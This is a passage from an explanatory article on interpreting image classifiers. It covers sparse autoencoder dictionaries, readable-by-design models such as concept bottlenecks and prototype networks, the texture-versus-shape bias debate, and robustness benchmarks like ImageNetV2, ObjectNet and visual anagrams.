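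The four-unit example shows why this can favour the right features. Suppose every entry has length 1, so that training can't lower the penalty by making the directions longer. The entry for a cat face is then about (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and it rebuilds (1, 1, 0, 0) with an activity of 1.41. A dictionary with one entry for each unit would also rebuild it perfectly, but its penalty would be higher because it would need an activity of 1 for A and 1 for B, a total of 2. With a dog in front of a car, however, the combination is (1, 1, 1, 1). "Dog snout" plus "front of a car" rebuilds this with a total activity of 2.83, but so does "cat face" plus "window", so the loss doesn't favour the true description.

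The penalty also makes active entries slightly too weak. If the cat-face entry has activity z, the loss is (1.41 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1.41 − λ/2 instead of 1.41. A common variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k most active entries and sets the rest to zero.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. The known family of curve detectors had gaps, curves that no single unit detected. The autoencoders recovered additional curve detectors that filled some of these gaps. This is encouraging because researchers had already studied the curve detectors closely and had a good idea of what was missing.

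### Whether people can understand the entries

Most recent tests use vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into square patches and mix information between the patches at each layer. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of three such networks. They then rated whether each of 640 examples per layer had a clear meaning, without being told which examples were of dictionary entries and which were of single units. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the entries clearer than the units in every layer.

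The researchers also labelled about 6,600 entries by hand, including one that responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Early layers have entries for colours and lines, including curve detectors that together cover every angle. This is better evidence than Olah and colleagues had that quite different networks learn the same features. Entries in the middle layers were harder to interpret, and some seemed to represent things like the space between two objects.

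Connecting entries across layers can produce something like a readable rule. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important entries in the early layers responded to green. Entries for round shapes appeared by the seventh layer and entries for round fruit by the ninth, followed by one that responded only to Granny Smiths. This is a plausible way to recognise the apple, but it doesn't show how much of the network's computation a few entries can account for.

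*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. If an entry has a clear meaning, someone who knows that meaning should be able to predict where the entry will be active. One program wrote a caption for each part of a picture. A language model guessed what the entry represented from the captions and the entry's activity, then used that guess to predict its activity in other pictures. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

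All 27 autoencoders tested rebuilt the original activity well, accounting for 89% to 99% of its variation, but their average scores for predicting the entries ranged from 0.02 to only 0.43. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity well without producing a dictionary that people can understand. Other common measures of interpretability were mostly inconsistent with the prediction score and with one another.

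The captions may partly explain the low scores, because they leave out much of what is in a picture. Shuffling them reduced one autoencoder's score from 0.35 to about zero, so they did carry useful information, but a low score could still mean a bad caption rather than an unclear entry. A small survey gives the method some support. On 14 pictures, the language model's scores tended to rise and fall with people's (a correlation of 0.62), but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. The low scores are also compatible with the blind ratings, since an entry can be much clearer than a single unit and still not be clear enough for accurate predictions.

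### What makes an entry active

People usually name an entry after the part of the picture where it is most active. In a vision transformer this can be misleading, because information from one patch can affect activity at another.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activity of entries back to the image patches that produced it. One entry was most active on a patch of background floor, but the activity came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and only when a frowning face was also present. Han and colleagues called this entry "Despair". Another entry, which seemed to respond to open mouths, also needed eyes and a nose, so they described it as a roaring face.

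To check their method, they started with a blank picture and added patches from the original in order of importance. The entry's activity recovered much faster when they ranked patches by traced contribution than by where the entry was active. They also inspected the first 100 entries in each layer by eye. Mismatches between the active region and its cause were rare in the first layers but affected about 14% of entries in layer 22. So the active region is usually a fair guide to an entry's meaning, but less reliable in the late layers, where the most abstract entries are.

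### Removing an entry

If an entry represents evidence that the network uses, removing it should affect the classification. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a network that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature layer represents each photograph as a grid of 49 locations, with 768 numbers at each. Sharma trained a dictionary of 8,192 entries on these numbers, then chose eight that seemed to represent recognisable things such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each of the eight, Sharma used the 50 patches where it was most active.

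| Change | How often the network's answer changed |
|---|---|
| Blur the most active location and its neighbours | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same size | 4.5% |
| Set the entry to zero at its most active location | 0% |
| Set the entry to zero everywhere | 0% |

The dictionary identified parts of the picture that affected the network's output, but no single entry was essential. Blurring the larger area lowered the correct aircraft's score by 4.5 on average, while removing the entry everywhere lowered it by only about 0.1. Blurring is a much cruder change because it destroys everything in up to nine of the 49 locations, including evidence that other entries represent. Aircraft also have many recognisable parts, so plenty of other evidence may have remained after one entry was removed. Sharma suggests removing groups of related entries, which would be a fairer test of a feature that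 several entries share.

Removing one entry had a clearer effect in the study of vision transformers. Freight cars in ImageNet often carry graffiti, and the network had learned to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. The researchers found the entry for graffiti by examining a single photograph, and did the same for misleading cues in six other categories. They then compared the network's scores for pictures of the real object and pictures that contained only the misleading cue. The real object scored higher in about 85.4% of such pairs before they removed the entry and 90.4% afterward, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

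This probably worked better than removing Sharma's entries for two reasons. The researchers chose the graffiti entry because it contributed strongly to the "freight car" score, whereas Sharma chose entries that were easy to recognise. The test pictures with graffiti also contained no freight car, so they provided less other evidence for that answer.

### Reading in a meaning that isn't there

A person who looks at a dozen pictures that activate an entry will usually find a common feature, but the network may be responding to something else. One of Sharma's entries seems to represent rear landing gear. However, the 50 patches that activated it most all came from Boeing 737s, and some showed the area around the engine. "Landing gear" and "part of a Boeing 737" fit those pictures about equally well.

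*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that this is a general problem. In a study of the language model BERT, people gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Another study found that even arbitrary directions often have plausible explanations, so an entry that seems to mean something might be no better than a random combination of units. Blind comparisons between entries and single units reduce this worry, because the raters had the same opportunity to invent meanings for both. They don't remove it, since people can agree on a meaning and still be wrong about the network.

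The entries also depend on researchers' choices. A small dictionary might have one entry for cats, while a larger one trained on the same network might have separate entries for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether this splitting is a problem. An entry can also represent a general category but miss one member, because a more specific entry represents that member instead. An entry for cats that stayed inactive for Siamese cats would look correct in nearly every example, but a rule based on it would be wrong about Siamese cats.

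Dictionaries also leave out information, some of it evidently important to a model's performance. When researchers replaced activity in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating each description of a component as a hypothesis until it has passed tests such as these:

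- Use the description to predict how active the component will be on new inputs, and what will change if someone removes it.
- Use it to predict unusual mistakes, or to construct an adversarial example by hand.
- Build a replacement part from the description and see whether the network still works, as with the curve detectors.
- Apply the same method to a small network whose weights people wrote themselves, so that they already know the right answer.
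- Use the description for a practical task, and compare the result with the best method that doesn't rely on it.

The last test is the most demanding, and Sharkey and colleagues report that interpretability tools have not been consistently useful in comparisons of this kind. The graffiti experiment compared removing the entries with SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training pictures in a category to find misleading cues. Removing the entries scored 90.4% on the same measure, slightly below SpuFix's 91.7%, but the researchers had needed only one photograph per category to find the entries.

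## The view that the rule should be readable by design

Interpreting a trained network is slow and uncertain, and some researchers think engineers should avoid the need for it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that when a decision has serious consequences, people should train a model they can read from the start. She objects to the common practice of training an opaque "black box" model and then building a second, simpler model to explain it.

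In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation of a black box model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched what the black box computes in every case, it would equal the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its user can't tell which cases those are.

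An explanation can closely match a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a substitute model that used race could have high fidelity, meaning that it gives the original model's answer in nearly all cases. But anyone who relied on the substitute as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model used race.

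Her example from vision is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's output. For one photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the network uses but not how it uses them.

Rudin goes further and says that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box either. That doesn't follow, because a bad explanation doesn't change a classifier's test results. Her argument is stronger against treating the explanation as an extra reason to trust the classifier.

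### Readable rules for tables

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful measurements. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate.

A neural network can also be readable if its inputs already have names. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, built one in which each unit in the first layer is an if-then rule. The inputs are all 0 or 1, and the unit computes

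w1·x1 + … + wn·xn − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

and switches on only if the result is exactly 1. Give "pointed ears" a weight of 0.8 and "long muzzle" a weight of −0.5. An animal with pointed ears and a short muzzle gets 0.8 − 0.8 + 1 = 1, so the unit switches on. A long muzzle would lower the result to 0.5, and ears that aren't pointed would lower it to 0.2 or less. The unit therefore means "pointed ears and not a long muzzle". The network answers "yes" if any of its selected rules is satisfied. Qiao and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary deep networks, but on tables, where someone has already recorded the attributes.

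Rudin also suspects that when many different models are about equally accurate, a large enough collection of them will include one that people can read. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 were about equally accurate, but they were also all about equally hard to read, so a large collection doesn't guarantee a readable model.

She accepts that vision needs its own definition of "readable", since a rule about a few pixels would be useless. Her argument also doesn't require anyone to replace a network that sorts pet pictures. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which makes the same case for readable models, lists image classification on the internet among low-stakes uses. The stakes are higher for medical images, and researchers have tried two main ways to make image classifiers readable.

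### Deciding from named attributes

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes, then decides from those attributes alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe a simple way to build one from an ordinary network, by resizing one layer to have one unit per attribute and adding a loss that pushes each unit towards the correct value of its attribute. The training photographs must be labelled with the attributes as well as the category.

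Suppose a cat-and-dog model has three attributes, each scored from 0 to 1, and training has produced this rule:

score = 2 × (pointed ears) + 3 × (slit pupils) − 4 × (long muzzle) + 0.5

A positive score means "cat". The photograph shows a cat in dim light, with its pupils wide open and a toy in its mouth. The network treats the toy as part of the muzzle.

| | Pointed ears | Slit pupils | Long muzzle | Score | Probability of "cat" |
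|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 33% |
| After the correction | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.9 | 95% |

A person reading the attributes notices that the muzzle value is wrong and sets it to 0. The second part of the model recalculates the score, and the answer changes from "dog" to "cat" without any retraining.

The rule's faults are visible too. A French bulldog's attributes are 1, 0 and 0, which give a score of 2.5, or "cat". Those values are already right, so there is nothing to correct. A cat with wide-open pupils has the same three values, so these attributes, like the ear and muzzle measurements, can't separate every cat from every dog.

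Engineers can train the two parts separately, with the second learning from the true attributes, or train both together. Koh and colleagues tested both approaches on knee X-rays, using ten attributes such as bone spurs to grade arthritis. They simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted attributes with recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

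Correcting attributes is most useful when they are easier to judge than the category. For example, a birdwatcher may see a wing's colour without knowing the species. Corrections are less useful for cats and dogs, because anyone who can see the muzzle can almost always tell which animal it is.

### Comparing patches with stored examples

A prototype network needs no list of attributes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, based the design on how people explain a difficult identification, by pointing to part of a picture and saying what it resembles. The network classifies a photograph in four steps:

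1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of seven by seven locations, with a list of numbers for each.
2. The network compares every location with stored lists called prototypes, ten for each category.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity of the best-matching location.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each category.

If d² is the squared distance between a location's numbers and a prototype's, the similarity is

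ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the result finite. With ε at 0.0001, a cat's ear at a squared distance of 0.02 from a stored cat ear gets 3.9. If its squared distance from a stored dog ear is 0.5, that comparison gets only 1.1.

During training, the computer replaces each prototype with the numbers from the closest patch in a training photograph of the same category. The network can therefore display the patch it used for comparison. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match to a stored head of that species scored 3.954, while the best match to a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. Some prototypes were patches of background. These usually matched patches from several species, and Chen and colleagues could remove them automatically.

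### The cost in accuracy

Researchers have tested both designs on the same collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird, so the useful comparison is between the two percentages in each row.

| Readable design | Underlying network | Accuracy with the readable design | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, both parts trained together | Inception-v3 | 80.1% | 82.5% |
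| Attributes, parts trained separately | Inception-v3 | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Prototypes | VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Prototypes | ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Prototypes | DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |

Models designed to be readable are usually a few percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks, but sometimes they lose no accuracy. On the knee X-rays, the attribute model trained in one go made slightly smaller errors than the ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). This supports Rudin's claim that readable design need not ruin accuracy.

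Three prototype networks added together reached 84.8% accuracy, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare this with three ordinary networks combined the same way, which would probably also beat a single one. The combined model also stores 6,000 patches, 30 for each species, so a person could check any one comparison but could hardly check the whole rule.

### Attribute scores that carry extra information

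The 80.1% in the table may partly depend on information that the attribute names don't mention. Researchers call this leakage. Return to the French bulldog and the cat in dim light, whose true attributes are identical. Suppose the network gives "pointed ears" a score of 0.95 for cats and 0.85 for bulldogs. A person reads both as "yes", but the second part of the model could use

score = 100 × (pointed ears) − 90

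which gives 5 for the cat and −5 for the bulldog. The unit labelled "pointed ears" now also carries a hidden signal for the species, and the readable rule is no longer the rule in use.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to this use of graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers, because graded scores keep some of the structure of the original picture. Training both parts together makes leakage easier, since the attribute units can then adjust to improve the final answer. When Koh and colleagues gave the attributes too little weight in one X-ray model, replacing its predicted attributes with the true ones made its final grades slightly worse.

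Accuracy scores can miss leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage more directly. It takes the attributes least related to the category and trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values must contain information besides the attributes.

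Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the hidden signal in the example, but the model would again classify the bulldog as a cat. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is normal, because real attribute lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird attributes, a model with very little leakage got 47.6% of species right. A model that added 500 unnamed units to those attributes got 73.3%.

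He proposes allowing the extra information but keeping it from interfering with corrections. He adds a second training loss that measures how wrong the answer is when every attribute is set to its true value, so the second part of the model has to use the attributes properly. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the leaky model trained with this loss to the five largest in the model with little leakage. On average 4.31 matched, compared with 4.45 between two training runs of the low-leakage model and 2.01 for a leaky model trained without the extra loss.

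This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil corrections, but weaker evidence that the leaky model is readable. Together, 500 small weights can have a large effect, and the gain of almost 26 points presumably came mostly from the unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that no model can fully explain its answers from an incomplete list. But a model with no leakage does fully explain its answers, even though many of them are wrong.

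Some researchers still hope to reduce leakage without losing accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises surplus information in the attribute scores during training. It reports less leakage, and performance that improves steadily as a simulated user corrects more attributes.

### Swapping one attribute

An attribute score can also be wrong in a way that ordinary photographs don't reveal. Most blue jays have blue crowns, so a network could recognise the species and then report "blue crown" without using the crown. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested this with 38,400 synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute had been swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

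| | Same attributes in ordinary photographs | Detected the new attribute | Correctly stopped reporting the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh-style model, parts trained separately | 95.9% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Koh-style model, parts trained together | 96.1% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 77.9% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | 79.4% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The concept embedding model, which represents each attribute with a list of numbers instead of one score, was the best of the attribute models at detecting the new attribute. Bader and colleagues say all of them did worse than chance, but a 50% baseline is a little misleading, because a model that never reported any attribute would score 0% on new attributes and 100% on old ones, and one model came close to doing that. The Koh-style models are more worrying because they often missed the yellow crown and kept reporting the blue one.

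Their training labels may be part of the reason. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote, so a model could get every attribute right by recognising the species. But training on labels for individual photographs didn't raise the scores for new attributes. The synthetic pictures might also be too unlike the models' training photographs, although Bader and colleagues used only species that a separate bird classifier had always recognised in generated pictures.

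Larger networks that learned from pictures and text also struggled when they had to choose among the possible values of an attribute. The best, EVA-CLIP, chose the new value 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for guessing. This matters because many newer readable models use such networks to detect attributes without hand-made labels.

### The part that stays unread

Both designs leave the hardest step inside an ordinary network. In the cat-and-dog model, people can read the sum of three attributes, but millions of weights turn the pixels into a score for "pointed ears", and that score could depend on other things in the photo, such as a sofa.

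People can also misread similarity in a prototype network. Someone who sees a cat's ear beside a stored ear might assume that they match in shape, when the network may have matched their colour or fur. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method for explaining the prototypes. This again relies on a separate explanation of a network people can't read, which is what Rudin wanted to avoid.

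Defenders can reply that the unread step is now smaller and easier to test. An engineer can photograph cats and dogs with pointed and folded ears and check the "pointed ears" score, as Bader and colleagues did with birds. Rudin herself describes readability as a spectrum, and a model with a few testable parts is more readable than one that gives only a final answer.

Koh and colleagues also found that named attributes can make a model rely less on backgrounds. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the model with both parts trained together. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appeared against several backgrounds in training and no single background predicted it well.

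The benefit would probably be smaller for cats and dogs. With only two categories, most long muzzles belong to dogs, so if the dogs are usually on lawns, long muzzles will usually appear with lawns too. "Pointed ears" would be less tied to the background, because German shepherds have them as well as cats.

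## Do networks use the cues that people use, and do those cues hold in new photographs?

A person and a network can both answer "cat" for the same photograph, the person because of the animal's shape and the network because of its fur. Researchers can't tell from ordinary photographs which cue was used, since a cat normally has both. They therefore make pictures in which the cues conflict, or remove one cue and measure how many answers change.

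### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of the resulting pictures shows a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. It gave the repainted version a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and nearly all the remaining probability went to two other animals that aren't cats.

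The full experiment covered 16 everyday categories, including cats, dogs and elephants. The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 of textures, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. They combined every category's shape with every category's texture and made five pictures for each combination, or 1,280 in all. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

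The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the design in which Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dogs' heads. A network can evidently have units that respond to how a head is arranged and still usually classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict.

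Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81% and performed better under most kinds of noise and distortion, none of which were in its training data. The same design can learn to rely on either shape or texture. Ordinary ImageNet photographs seem to let a network rely on texture because small details predict the category so well. When the researchers tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, its top five answers included the right category for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. A version trained and tested on the repainted photographs reached 10.0% on the same measure.

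They concluded that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture while people rely on shape, and that texture may be a shortcut. Many researchers accepted this for years. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, still treat the texture bias as well documented and attribute it to the convolutional design. That account fits poorly with how the repainted photographs affected ResNet-50.

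### Problems with the pictures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the experiment's design. Style transfer copies colours and small shapes along with the texture, so an "elephant" answer might not be a response to texture. It also covers the background, so evidence for the elephant fills the whole frame while evidence for the cat is confined to the cat. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which could have nudged unsure participants towards answering by shape.

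Geirhos and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In a control experiment, they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks' texture bias became weaker, as Burgert and colleagues' objection about backgrounds would predict, while people still preferred shape. Geirhos and colleagues found these pictures much harder to interpret, though, because a filled silhouette doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly.

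People may also have had trouble recognising the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the cues in samples of the original pictures and in a new set of their own. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between people on the original pictures was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people often couldn't tell that a surface was meant to be "clock" or "oven", the 95.9% overstates how firmly they prefer shape when they can recognise both cues.

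The score also has a weakness, because it leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks choosing freely among all of ImageNet's categories named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so the score left out most of their answers.

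Even with perfect pictures, a preference in a conflict wouldn't show which cue the network needs. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier computes

score = 2 × shape + 3 × texture

where each cue is 1 for a cat, −1 for a dog and 0 if it is missing, and a positive score means "cat". A cat's shape with a dog's fur scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer is "dog", and the same happens for every such picture. Its shape bias is 0%. But a cat with no visible fur texture scores 2, and one with no recognisable shape scores 3. Both answers are still "cat". This classifier always sides with texture, yet it can do without texture entirely.

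### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore measured what happens to accuracy when a cue is missing. They took 50 photographs in each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each one:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
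- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to grey.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second. They chose from a list of words instead of icons, and could click "not clear". The figures below are accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
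|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% on images without local shape. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people on every measure. Training made a large difference even between networks with the same design, as it had in the experiment with paintings.

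"Local shape" means the shape of parts, such as an ear or a muzzle. The photographs were 224 pixels across, so a piece of the 3 by 3 grid is about 75 pixels wide and can hold a whole ear. A piece of the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so it still shows fur, but the cuts go through many of the parts. ResNet-50 performed almost as well when whole parts moved around and much worse when the cuts went through them, so it seems to recognise the parts largely regardless of where they are.

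The two conclusions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", and accepted that a texture can contain small shapes. A jumble of cat ears and eyes might therefore count as texture by their definition and as local shape by Burgert and colleagues'. Both experiments are compatible with a network that adds up evidence from small regions and largely ignores how those regions fit together. Their results differ on whether fur alone is enough, and on that question the newer experiment, by Burgert and colleagues, is better evidence because shuffling leaves the fur within each piece untouched.

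The size of the difference is less certain, because the alterations weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures on a sample of ImageNet photographs, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by more than a fifth. The researchers accept that they can only reduce a cue, and that cues overlap too much to remove one without affecting others.

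Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the edges from a shuffled photograph onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, these lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54.0%, compared with 6.9% for real shuffling. With a 4 by 4 grid, the figures were 80.9% and 54.8%. The lines therefore explain part of the loss at 6 by 6, but probably not most of it. They barely affected ConvNeXtV2, which scored 91.1% with the 8 by 8 grid but still fell to 34.7% when the pieces moved.

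The comparison with people has other limits. The researchers mostly chose test photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Some of the networks had trained on pictures with missing or altered regions, which may have prepared them for shuffling. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, which is quite different from looking at a pet in everyday life.

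Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ResNet-50 using a different method. They made separate pictures of pure shape and pure texture, from ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. But they chose categories whose cues were clear to both networks and people, which may have pushed the result towards balance. They also criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture.

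### Texture that belongs to the animal

Texture can be a useful cue. Sawada and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one whose filters take in a wider area, which favours shape. The wide-filter network scored 57.6% on sketches, against 54.5% for the ordinary one, but only 45.0% on photographs of dog breeds, against 71.5%. Wider filters may miss small shapes as well as fine texture, so the gap on breeds may not be due to texture alone, but a dog's coat is an obvious way to tell one breed from another.

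Burgert and colleagues found a similar pattern across all 1,000 ImageNet categories. When they reduced texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy, less than it kept on the 16 broad categories. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, which has a distinctive wavy coat, was among the categories where texture mattered most. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories.

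Fur is part of the cat, unlike a sofa or a source tag. It is a poor cue only in photographs that blur it, hide it or show a hairless Sphynx. Whether a network's cues are good enough therefore depends on which photographs it has to classify.

### New photographs of familiar things

The mathematical guarantee behind a test score covers only photographs from the same source as the test. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar tested how much this matters by collecting 10,000 new photographs for a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The networks that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one, so the old test's rankings were still informative after years of reuse.

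Much of the drop may come from how the researchers selected the photographs. They tried to match the two sets by how often people agreed with a label, which they estimated from a limited number of people per photograph. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2020 that random error in these estimates made the new set harder than it appeared. After they corrected for this error, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

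For ObjectNet, also from 2019, Barbu and colleagues deliberately had people photograph household objects at home at unusual angles and against assigned backgrounds. A chair might be lying on its side, for example. Networks of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ObjectNet contains no cats or dogs, but the result shows how much an ImageNet score could depend on objects appearing in their usual positions and places.

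Scores have since risen. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 scored about 26% on ObjectNet, but by 2025 the strongest image networks scored roughly 80% or more on both collections. Smaller systems still score well below that. *LAGO* (2026) reports 65.45% on ImageNetV2 for a method that uses a small CLIP network to pick the category whose description best matches the picture. Two other recent systems scored 61.74% and 49.01% in the same comparison.

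The reason the scores rose is less clear. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that was trained on billions of pictures and videos from Facebook and Instagram and reaches 89.3% on the standard ImageNet test. The paper also reports strong results on unusual kinds of picture, but few kinds are unfamiliar to a network trained on that much data. A network might recognise an overturned chair because it uses the chair's structure, or because people have posted plenty of pictures of overturned chairs. The difference matters to someone who wants to predict the next failure, but not to someone who only wants correct answers.

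### The same parts in a different arrangement

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that networks can't solve using local evidence alone. An image generator makes a picture of a wolf, for example, from 16 square pieces that form an elephant when rearranged. A network gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time. Networks confined to small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the seams between pieces aren't enough to solve the test.

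A network's ImageNet accuracy can reveal little about how well it will do on the rearranged pairs. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs got 76.35% of ImageNet right but only 23.61% of the pairs. A SigLIP vision transformer of the same size, trained on pictures and text, got 74.96% of ImageNet right and 77.78% of the pairs. The published percentages for the pairs are all multiples of 1/72, so there were presumably 72 pairs, and the difference between 17 correct and 56 is far too large to be luck.

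Doshi and colleagues also looked inside a third transformer, DINOv2, which scored 61.11% on the pairs. The score fell sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with nearby patches, but barely changed when they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones available. This is direct evidence that the network was combining information from across the picture.

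Networks trained on repainted photographs had a much higher shape bias than ordinary ones but did little better on the pairs. Making texture less useful evidently doesn't teach a network how the parts fit together. Across 86 networks, good scores on the pairs correlated with resistance to noise (0.81) and with relying on the object instead of its background (0.76). These networks also differ in size and training data, so the correlations don't prove that using the arrangement of parts causes the other benefits.

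### Failing on the same photographs

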